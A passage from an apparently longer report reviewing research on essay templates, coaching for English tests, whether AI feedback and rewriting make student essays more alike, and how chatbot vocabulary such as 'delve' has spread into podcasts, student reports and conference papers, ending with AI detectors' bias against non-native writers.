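Wray and Pegg explain why human examiners can't just ignore memorized English. A beginner may reproduce a memorized sentence perfectly while a better learner makes mistakes trying to express the same idea. Native speakers also memorize useful phrases such as "in summary", so it would be unfair to penalize learners for using them. The balance of language across the whole essay was more revealing. In one essay that examiners had found suspicious, almost all the correct English was either generic or copied from the question.

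Coaching can raise scores on a human-marked test without much evidence that students' English has improved. In *Teaching to the test*, Trenkic and Hu (2021) compared 45 students in Shanghai who took a four-week IELTS course with 44 people who took no course. The course included 18 hours on each of the four parts of the test. Students worked through past papers and learned, among other things, to memorize paragraphs and reuse them for similar topics. Their average overall score rose from 5.66 to 6.26 on the nine-point scale, while the other group's rose from 5.93 to 6.02. Two experienced IELTS instructors marked the writing, in which the coached group gained 0.45 points and the other group 0.09. The coached group did not improve more than the other group in vocabulary, sentence comprehension or a general English test.

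Green had found little advantage in dedicated IELTS courses, but Trenkic and Hu suspect that the British courses he studied were genuinely trying to teach English. In their own comparison, they didn't assign people to the course at random, and the coached group started lower, so it had more room to improve. None of the other English tests involved writing an essay, so those tests could have missed a real improvement in writing. Still, four weeks of coaching for a human-marked test produced the kind of gain that critics of machine scoring worry about.

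Human examiners also seem to reward some of the features that make templates attractive. *What changes and what doesn't*, a study of people who retook IELTS, found that essays tended to get higher writing scores when they were longer, used rarer and more varied words, and had fewer contractions. The test takers' essays also became longer and more formal over successive attempts. These features may be signs of better English, but a template can supply all of them.

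South Korea has an industry that teaches essay templates. In *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, Sugene Kim (2021) interviewed four students who had prepared for the writing part of ETS's TOEFL. They described private cram schools, called hagwons, where students memorize the templates. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style*, a tutor's summary of the study, says that a template may run to 300 or 350 words, and the student adds only 20 or 30. One star teacher's templates were famous for "mesmerizing" ETS's essay raters, so students at least believed that the templates worked on human raters.

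Jieun Kim, then a doctoral student in Hawaii, analyzed ten recorded TOEFL writing lectures from two hagwons with combined revenue of more than $150 million in 2019. She reports in her abstract, in the University of Hawaii's *Ph.D. Student Jieun Kim*, that the lectures covered vocabulary, grammar and organization, but gave about as much attention to tactics such as memorizing templates, inventing examples and gaming the scoring system. ETS scores TOEFL essays with both people and software, so we can't tell from these lectures how much each influenced the teaching.

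Kim's later study, *Inside the digital hagwons* (2024), helps a little. It found that teachers in nine TOEFL reading lectures mostly taught reading skills and strategies relevant to the test. Computers mark the reading section too, but teaching for it may differ from essay preparation because reading questions have right answers, while essay questions on predictable kinds of topics leave room for prepared material. Duolingo's *The washback effect* also reports that score-raising tricks were the least common kind of preparation for its own machine-scored test, though Duolingo has as much reason as Pearson to want that result.

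High stakes and a predictable essay task therefore seem to be more important causes of templates than machine scoring. The effect of machine scoring is easier to see in speech, where people changed their pace, voice or accent because they thought software was scoring them. For essays, the PTE and IELTS differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the scorer.

Human raters sometimes notice templates. TOEFL Resources (2021) quotes a 2018 ETS report in which raters found memorized "shell text" common in GRE essays by candidates from China. But raters and Pearson's detector both depend on candidates sharing templates. The most successful Korean tutors reportedly write a different one for each student to make detection harder, which only some families can afford. A chatbot could do the same for anyone in seconds. Candidates would then memorize AI-written prose and reproduce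 it in a supervised exam, and the detector would have no matching template on its list.

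## Does AI feedback make essays more alike?

PTE candidates who memorize the same template write similar essays because they copy the same text, but AI feedback could make essays similar without any template. If a whole school year gets feedback from one model, and most of the students are told to put the thesis first, their essays will be more alike in that respect, even if every student revises in her own words. The effect should be larger if students let the model revise for them.

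There is good evidence that essays become more alike when a model rewrites them, but little evidence on whether a model's comments have the same effect. Either could affect the training data of later models, since rewritten essays can carry a model's style into that data even if no student has learned to write that way.

### Three ways to measure similarity

Researchers often compare essays through embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If A and B are the lists for two essays, then

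cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for their overall size. Two texts with the same profile score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The average score over all pairs of essays in a class measures how alike the essays are.

Most of that average reflects the topic. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, student essays answering the same question had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for different questions on the same topic and 0.16 for different topics. A change in how students write may therefore barely affect the average. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes a study by Sourati and colleagues in which three models rewrote thousands of human texts. In 87 percent of cases, the original and the rewrite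 had a meaning similarity above 0.95, yet rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent. Some researchers instead use embeddings trained to recognize authors. These capture more style, but it is hard to tell which writing habits affect them.

A second method is to measure a feature, such as sentence length, and see how much it varies between writers:

share of variance lost = 1 − (variance after / variance before)

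In the earlier example, five students write sentences that average 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 words. If editing moves each of them halfway to 18, their averages become 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22. The variance falls from 32 to 8, a loss of 75 percent, although the differences between students have only halved. Percentage losses of variance therefore make the change sound larger than it is. This method also misses any feature that nobody chose to measure.

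The third method compares vocabulary. If P and Q are the shares of each word in two texts, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between two texts is 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. It ignores word order, so "The pool costs too much, but the town should keep it" and "The town should keep the pool, but it costs too much" have a divergence of 0, although they lean towards opposite conclusions. Swapping a few words for synonyms raises the divergence without changing the argument.

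All of these methods can compare an essay with its own first draft, to show how much it has changed, or with other students' essays, to measure homogenization.

### Letting the model write

The earliest experiments looked at people writing with a model. Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a model trained further on human feedback. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* reports in its review of earlier work that writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more similar. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in short stories. Readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more.

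A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect. Its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Most of these studies measured similarity of meaning, so the estimate is weak evidence about prose style.

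Abdulhai and colleagues looked at how the effect depends on what people use the AI for. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They then split the 55 by how much of the essay the model had written, using the writers' own estimates and the chat transcripts. The model had written less than 40 percent of the essay for 28 people, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 had relied on it heavily.

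On a two-dimensional map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from everyone else's. Essays by people who had mainly used AI for information or advice were spread among those written without AI. Heavy users were about 69 percent more likely than the control group to take a neutral position, and their essays had about half as many pronouns. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

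The 55 people chose how to use the model, so the comparison between heavy and light users isn't randomized. Someone with no strong views on money and happiness might both use the model heavily and write a neutral essay. The mapping technique, t-SNE, can also make clusters look more separate than they are. Still, the clustering is probably real, since much of this text came from one model answering one question.

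*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a larger randomized experiment, which did not find that AI made essays more alike. 211 students at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. A detector classified 22 percentage points more of the text as AI-generated in the group allowed to use AI. But the average similarity between essays was only 0.003 higher in that group, which was indistinguishable from zero.

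The two results are compatible, because heavy users' essays could have become more alike without the Middlebury study detecting it. About 70 percent of the Middlebury students with access used AI, and 36 percent of those users had it do at least some of the work for them, so these heavy users made up about a quarter of the group. If we pick two essays from the group at random, both will come from heavy users only about one time in sixteen. Even if the similarity of those pairs rose from 0.79 to 0.84, the group's average would rise by only about 0.003.

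The Middlebury result may still be the better guide to an ordinary class. It compares everyone who had access to AI with everyone who didn't, while the cluster on the map contains only the people who relied on AI most. The Middlebury students also earned lottery tickets for good essays. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* points out that participants without proper incentives may accept the first AI suggestion just to finish quickly. But the Middlebury study measured similarity in meaning, so the essays could have become more alike in style without changing the result much.

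People can also try to edit the AI's style out. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to try this with texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. A model wrote a draft of about 150 words from details the participant supplied, and the participant edited it. The same people wrote without AI for other tasks. The researchers used embeddings trained to recognize authors to compare the texts.

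Editing made the drafts sound more like the person, but the edited texts were still closer to the model's style, and to other people's edited texts, than to the person's own unassisted writing. As a group, they varied more than the raw AI drafts but much less than the unassisted texts. Participants nevertheless tended to think that their edited texts represented their style well. Students who try to protect their own voices by rejecting whatever doesn't sound like them may therefore not notice how much of the model's style is left.

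### The same draft and the same comments

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether asking a model to revise a finished draft is safer than asking it to write one. They used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised it. The researchers then gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

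Each essay therefore has a human revision and several model revisions, all based on the same text and the same advice. Neither the student's ability and opinions nor the quality of the comments can explain the difference between them. The students also couldn't have used a chatbot. The remaining explanation is the difference between how a student revises and how a model does. That includes effort, since a tired student may act on three comments out of ten while a model acts on all of them.

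The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in different directions. The models' revisions changed it more, mostly in the same direction, towards a region of the map where no human essay had been. The models might have made larger changes because they applied the comments more thoroughly, but that doesn't easily explain the shared direction, because different essays had received different comments.

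Vocabulary changed too. The vocabulary divergence between first draft and revision was mostly 0.2 to 0.3 for students. It averaged 0.48 for Claude Haiku, the model that changed meaning the least, and nearly three times the human level for GPT-5 mini. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns.

One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, but America still isn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported her conclusion.

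Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models change the meaning of what people write, but Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting mostly preserved it. They may disagree partly because they used different models and instructions, and partly because of how they measured change. A map of embeddings has no natural scale, so a modest change can look large on it. If a rewrite reverses an essay's reasoning, as in the two sentences about the pool, its similarity to the original might still be 0.95 because most of the content is the same.

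The revision experiment is also stronger evidence of a shift than of homogenization. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the edited essays as less diverse, but the arrows on their map and their vocabulary figures show how far each essay moved from its draft. For the essays to become more alike, those that started far from the style the model edits toward would have to move further than those that started close to it.

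### Pulling every essay to the same level

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* provides evidence that AI feedback makes essays more alike. The study started with 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US electoral college. GPT-5 mini rewrote each essay three times, following a different instruction each time, and wrote another 1,375 from scratch, for a total of 6,875 essays. GPT-5 then rated every essay on overall quality and five structural features.

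The first instruction was just to improve the essay. The second was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments with rebuttals, and improve the logical links between paragraphs. The third was for the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. The table shows the change in variance between essays from the originals, so a negative figure means the essays became more alike.

| Feature | "Improve" | Specific advice | "Your own way" |
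|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, lost by far the most variety. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 70 to 78 percent, which differs slightly from its table.) With the simple instruction to improve, the third of essays with the lowest cohesion rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the top third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. Essays that started further from the model's usual level moved further towards it, as homogenization requires.

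A teacher might be delighted that the weakest essays became much easier to follow, but the change in originality is harder to welcome. The average originality score of the 34 essays with the most unusual structures fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while that of the most conventional ones rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because essays picked for extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores the next time. But the overall variance also fell, which regression to the mean wouldn't cause by itself.

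The increase in the range of perspectives is weak evidence that the essays' viewpoints became more diverse. The students' essays averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so many of them had little room to score lower, and adding a second viewpoint to some of them would increase the variance. The 4 percent increase under specific advice is too small to distinguish from no change, and there was hardly any increase among the essays on car-free cities. The rating also reflects how many viewpoints an essay includes and how well it combines them, but not which viewpoints they are, so the ratings could become more varied even if the model added the same counterargument to 500 essays.

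The result for depth of argument is more encouraging. A vague request made essays more alike in depth, while specific advice made them much more varied and also deeper on average. Perhaps the model had to respond to each student's argument when told to strengthen it, but could follow its usual pattern when told only to improve the essay. Specific advice didn't preserve the variety in cohesion, though.

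All of these figures depend on GPT-5's ratings. GPT-5 may give almost any fluent, model-written essay about a 4 for cohesion, in which case some of the apparent loss of variety would come from how it rates essays rather than from the essays themselves. No students took part in the rewriting. Students can reject suggestions or argue with the model, although the wedding-vow experiment suggests they would keep more of the model's style than they realize.

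If a model pulls everyone towards the same style, people whose writing starts far from that style could lose more of their own. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied this with Indian and American writers, and Abdulhai and colleagues summarize the finding as a homogenization of prose towards Western norms. Writing from the two countries could become more alike mainly because the Indian writers changed, and a single average for everyone would not show this.

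### Comments without rewriting

In all of these experiments, the model could write or rewrite the text. Researchers have studied feedback without rewriting for much longer, under the name "automated writing evaluation". This software comments on a draft, usually scores it, and lets the student try again.

AI feedback improves students' writing slightly on average. ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback?* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 2,800 high school and college students. The article equates the average gain to about 7 percentile points on a standardized test, with larger gains for multilingual students and wide variation between studies. Some of the studies measured only revisions of the same draft, while others gave students a new task.

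Computer feedback seems to improve writing less than other kinds of feedback do. *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing* (Ernst, 2025) cites an analysis of children in grades 1 to 8 in which feedback from adults improved writing by 0.87 standard deviations, self-assessment by 0.62, peer feedback by 0.58, and computer feedback by 0.38. Ernst's own experiment used a commercial tool from before ChatGPT. Four college writing instructors compared 85 pairs of essays, with one essay in each pair treated by the tool, and chose the treated version less than half the time. The tool flagged problems such as passive sentences and vague wording, so fixing what software flags apparently doesn't always improve an essay in a teacher's judgment.

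The largest body of data comes from Utah, where more than 130,000 students in grades 4 to 10 used a system called Utah Compose. It scored their writing on six traits and gave immediate suggestions. Students gained 9.14 points on the state's 900-point test of reading and writing in the first year, 4.38 in the second and 1.37 in the third. The researchers suspected that students used the system less as they moved on to high school.

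One of its suggestions was to add "strong verbs, specific nouns, adjectives and adverbs". Comments like this might make essays more alike even if the software rewrites nothing. A teacher might give that advice to a student whose prose is bare, and tell another whose prose is overloaded to cut half her adjectives. If software gives the same tip to thousands of students and they follow it, their writing should become more similar in that respect. The tips may have changed little, since the gains on the state test were small, but scores are a poor guide to style. PTE candidates changed their essays a great deal without necessarily writing any better.

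More recent trials use chatbots. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites two of them. In one, with 459 German secondary students, feedback from GPT-3.5 improved revisions and motivation. In the other, with 259 university students, AI feedback had its strongest effects on organization, which is also where one would most expect a model to impose a standard pattern. But students can improve the organization of their essays in many ways, and one can't tell from an average score whether they all chose the same one.

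According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, no earlier work was known to have systematically measured how AI help affects variety in the structure of students' writing. ASCD's summary of the Utah data and the meta-analysis reports only average gains. Those averages might hide some convergence that schools want. If feedback helps weak writers most, as some studies suggest, the gap in quality between students will shrink, whether or not their styles become more alike.

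The best indirect evidence suggests that comments homogenize essays less than rewriting does. In the trial of 100 writers, people who mainly used the model for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those written without it. The students of 2021 also revised in different directions after receiving comments. But the people in the trial chose how to use the model, and the students' comments came from human experts, who might comment less uniformly than an LLM.

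Researchers could test this with the essays from *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, in which each teaching assistant saw AI suggestions for one assignment but not for the other. They could measure how similar the students' essays were before and after revision in each condition. If the essays became more alike only when the assistants had seen AI suggestions, the resulting comments would be the likely cause. Comments straight from an AI grader could well have a larger effect, because a teaching assistant can ignore a generic suggestion.

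### After the AI is gone

To find out whether a student has learned a new style from a chatbot, researchers need to have her write again without it, because her essays may resemble everyone else's only while she is using it.

About a week later, students in the Middlebury experiment returned and spent 20 minutes writing a new essay on the same topic, without AI or any other resources. The essays of those who had used AI earlier were no more alike than the others. The difference in detected AI text between the groups fell from 22 percentage points to less than one. Graders still rated the essays of the group given AI access earlier 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this could be due to chance. If the gain is real, it seems to come from knowing more about the topic rather than from picking up a chatbot's style.

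A single 35-minute session may be too short to change how someone writes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave people more time with the AI. They randomly assigned 61 university students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days, then had all of them take tests without it the next day and a month later. One task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects. The table shows the average similarity between answers to this task.

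| | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Five days of ChatGPT use | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| First day after ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A month later | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group's ideas were more alike while they used it, and still somewhat more alike a month later, when the boost to their creativity had gone. This is the most direct evidence that some convergence can outlast the tool. But the gap between the groups was twice as large after a month as on the first day without ChatGPT, which is odd because the effect should fade. The final test used a different object, a sponge, and each group had only about 30 people, so a few participants who thought of the same uses could explain much of that gap.

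De Rooij and Biskjaer also pooled studies that tested people again on new tasks, and found signs of lasting homogenization. This evidence comes from only a few studies, and they call it preliminary in Dolan (2026), *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

Two people can also think of the same uses for a sponge and describe them in very different prose. A more relevant test of whether AI grading changes how students write would measure their style in unaided essays after months of AI comments on their own drafts. Without such a test, the evidence that essays become more alike because they contain AI-written sentences is much stronger than the evidence that students learn to write such sentences themselves.

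## Is human prose at large moving towards the style of AI models?

A week after a single session with AI, students' essays were no more alike than other people's. But many people now read AI-written text every day, which could still slowly change how they talk and write in public. Such a change would matter for the third link of the loop, because web crawlers copy chatbot-like prose regardless of why people wrote it that way.

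Speech is a good place to start, because it is harder to paste a chatbot's sentence into a conversation than into an essay.

### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts, in a data set that now runs to April 2026. They used a classifier to remove episodes that sounded scripted. To find out which words ChatGPT favors, they had GPT models edit human-written texts and checked which words became more common; "delve" ranked first.

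Comparing "delve" before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would mix the effect of ChatGPT with everything else that was changing in podcasts. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control, which is an estimate of how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT. They took words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, left out close synonyms of "delve", and looked for a weighted mix whose popularity had followed that of "delve" before the release:

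expected share of episodes = w₁ × share with word 1 + w₂ × share with word 2 + …

The weights add up to 1 and stay fixed afterwards. Suppose that "delve" used to appear in 2 percent of episodes, always halfway between "ladder" at 1 percent and "harbor" at 3 percent, so that each of those two words gets a weight of one half. If "ladder" stays at 1 percent and "harbor" rises to 3.4 percent, the expected share for "delve" is 2.2 percent. An actual share of 3.2 percent would be about 45 percent higher than expected.

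The table shows how far the real use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7 percent below its control in the first period. The rise in science and technology podcasts is the best supported of these results, with a 95 percent interval from 22 to 63 percent. When the researchers ran the same procedure on words with no connection to ChatGPT, only about one in a hundred differed as much from its control.

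"Delve" was not the only word that spread. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became rarer, although the change was clear for only 15 of them. Some, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out on various earlier dates, the effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that ChatGPT merely adopted words that were already spreading.

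They also tested whether people pick up words from a chatbot. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People also pick up words from one another this way, and three minutes is too short to show whether the effect lasts. But the experiment shows that exposure alone can change what people say, even when nobody is grading them or pasting a chatbot's text.

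In a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) searched 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts for 34 words that chatbots overuse, and found 20 of them. Together, these 20 words became roughly 23 percent more common after 2022, while their synonyms hardly changed. Fourteen of the words became more common and six became less common. "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly, and the increase in "delve" was not significant.

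The apparent disagreement about "delve" comes mostly from a difference in the amount of data. Anderson and colleagues found that the word became 47 percent more common, close to the 44 percent that Yakura and colleagues found. But in Anderson and colleagues' smaller study, people said "delve" about 31 times before 2022 and 50 times after it, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Their data also runs into 2025, when "delve" was already going out of fashion.

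The study's bigger weakness is that it has no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. The researchers took the same number of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022, but the episodes differed in length. Lex Fridman's interviews supplied about 21 percent of the words in the first period and 31 percent in the second, so some of the change could come from their larger share. The word "align" may have become more common because people on technology podcasts talk a lot about aligning AI.

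Together, the two studies are decent evidence that some people who talk about science and technology have picked up a few dozen words from chatbots. They provide little evidence about the features that matter most for essays, such as where the thesis goes or how many reasons follow it. Anderson and colleagues also note that use of the same words rose much more sharply in writing than in speech, which suggests that most of the increase in writing comes from AI assistance.

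### What changed in students' reports

*Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (Mak and Walasek, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding from the University of Warwick that the use of "delve" and similar words rose and then fell. Mak and Walasek analyzed 4,820 reports written by 2,000 psychology undergraduates between 2016 and 2025, and counted eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "underscore". The reports also became more formal and more positive. When a GPT model rewrote reports from before ChatGPT, it made several of the same changes, which suggests that AI assistance caused the shift in the students' writing.

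*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,619 reports written for nearly the same assignment in an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. Every semester, students chose from the same four data sets and built the same kind of model. Their style moved closer to that of four LLMs, most of all in the first and last fifths of the reports (roughly the introduction and conclusion).

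That pattern also fits AI assistance. A chatbot can write a plausible introduction about bike sharing without seeing the student's results, but it needs the results to write the middle. A habit that students had learned themselves would probably appear more evenly across sections.

The students' style also moved closer to that of experts in statistics journals, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The LLM texts in the comparison were continuations of journal articles, so moving towards them partly means moving towards journal prose, which is roughly the aim of the course. Still, it would be odd if students had suddenly become much better at writing journal prose by themselves just when chatbots arrived.

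### Forty-four years of conference papers

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The papers have become harder to read. On the Flesch reading ease scale, where lower scores mean longer words and sentences, the typical paper's score fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 28.3 in 2023 and 18.6 in 2026.

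The 2024 conference, whose papers were submitted in September 2023, was the first for which authors could have made much use of chatbots. The shift towards longer words seems to have started around 2021 or 2022, so chatbots can't have started it. But reading ease fell by 4.0 points in the three years to 2023 and by 9.7 in the three years after. Kosch and colleagues conclude that LLMs accelerated an existing trend. This is plausible, but the conference also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors, and its subject matter moved towards AI.

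The papers did not clearly become more alike. The vocabulary within each paper became more varied, by about 19 percent on one measure. Kosch and colleagues treat this as evidence against homogenization, but it is fairly weak, since a thousand papers could each use the same varied vocabulary. A better test is the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper. That share was about a tenth higher from 2021 to 2025 than in the decade before, then returned to its earlier level in 2026.

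*Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar combination in abstracts on arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. An index of LLM style, based on dashes and the words "significant", "crucial" and "showcase", jumped after early 2023, yet the total vocabulary of the abstracts grew faster than before. Some of that growth may just reflect the number of abstracts, since more abstracts bring in more words whoever writes them.

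A third kind of evidence concerns the traces that an author's native language leaves in their English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two models to guess which of eight language backgrounds an abstract's authors had, counting American and British English separately. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

| Period | First model | Second model |
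|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, around the time machine translation became much better. The later decline was not statistically significant, although with only 400 abstracts per period the study could have missed a modest real decline. Chinese authors remained easy to identify, while the models increasingly misclassified British authors as American.

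When Utami and Sasano had LLMs rewrite the oldest abstracts, the traces faded far more than they had over the whole period. The first model's score on a combined measure of accuracy, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to between 0.37 and 0.46. Rewriting everything with an LLM would therefore remove much of this variety, and authors evidently haven't done that.

### Why "delve" went out of fashion

CHI authors used "delve" 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024, and 0.06 times in 2026. If people were simply absorbing AI style, its best-known words should have kept spreading.

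Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. The use of "delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. One explanation is that writers learned to avoid them. The use of "significant" and "additionally" kept rising. These words are too common to be taken as proof of ChatGPT use, and the paper that pointed them out got less attention.

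The other explanation is that the models changed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than the early GPT models did. Later GPT versions tend to remove the word when they edit a text. An author who never thought about "delve" would therefore use it less after switching to a newer model.

Geng and Trotta favor avoidance, because the fall started a month before GPT-4o came out. A month is a short gap, but the podcasts also offer some support. If people had simply stopped hearing "delve" from chatbots, they should have returned to their old rate of using it. In the sample from all podcast categories, they ended up 35 percent below the expected rate, which would fit avoidance. However, the synthetic control is less reliable so long after the release, and the interval around that figure runs from 7 to 57 percent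 below.

Avoidance probably started the decline, and newer models probably contributed to it. But "underscore" also became known as an AI word, and its use at CHI still rose from 0.83 per 10,000 words in 2024 to 1.23 in 2026.

A fall in marker words doesn't mean people are using AI less, either. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became rarer but didn't disappear.

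Newer models have also brought new habits. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,744 papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026, looking at phrases that state a claim by denying something else. "Rather than" had become about seven times as common, and "X, not Y" nine or ten times as common after correcting for false matches. The notorious "not X but Y" rose only modestly, from 0.097 to 0.126 uses per 1,000 words.

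The researchers then had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers. The phrase "rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the original papers and 0.08 times in GPT-4o's versions, but 1.62 and 1.98 times in those by the newer GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol. A researcher who had defined AI style in 2024 by looking at GPT-4o would have missed this phrase. Studies that track a fixed list of old marker words could therefore report that AI style is fading while authors are adopting the style of newer models.

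Two of the researchers also labeled uses of "rather than" as legitimate or annoying, without knowing where each came from. They found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of those from 2019. They seldom agreed on which ones, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that would annoy a given reader. If more readers come to feel this way, writers may use "rather than" less, as happened with "delve".

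### People moving in opposite directions

Some people may be moving away from AI style even if the average is moving towards it. *Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) compared what each of 2,100 people wrote before and after ChatGPT's release. They were users of Discord, a chat platform, so most of the text was presumably ordinary conversation, although the paper presents this as a study of creative writing.

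The researchers trained an old model, GPT-2, on text from before 2022 and compared it with the newer Llama 3. They counted a message as more AI-like if it was easy for Llama 3 to predict but hard for GPT-2. By this and other measures of style, 18 percent of the users moved towards AI style, 21 percent moved away from it, and 41 percent changed little in style but talked more about AI. The rest didn't fit any group.

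This is evidence against everyone converging, though the measure is questionable. Llama 3 is larger and was trained on more recent text, so it would also be better at predicting new slang or discussion of a new video game. Some people would have moved in each direction by chance. The researchers interpret the second group as preserving a distinctively human style on purpose, but they didn't ask anyone, and these people might never have used a chatbot.

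### Detectors as graders

Writers can choose whether to avoid "delve" to look like careful researchers, but a student whose college uses an AI detector is in effect graded by an AI that marks down model-like prose. A bad score has serious consequences for the student.

Some LLMs used as judges seem to score predictable text higher, while many AI detectors treat it as a sign of AI writing. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) describes an early test in which detectors flagged over 60 percent of TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers and fewer than 10 percent of essays by native speakers, probably because people with a smaller English vocabulary choose more predictable words.

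Detectors vary so much that a general error rate is meaningless. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after a professional editor had corrected the English. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The table shows how often five of the detectors flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when people are very unlikely to have used chatbots to write them.

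| Detector | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags every manuscript presumably has a badly chosen threshold, and no college should use it. The same human editing led some detectors to rate the text as more likely to be AI-written and others to rate it as less likely. A student who wants her prose to look human can't know which way to change it unless she knows which detector her college uses.

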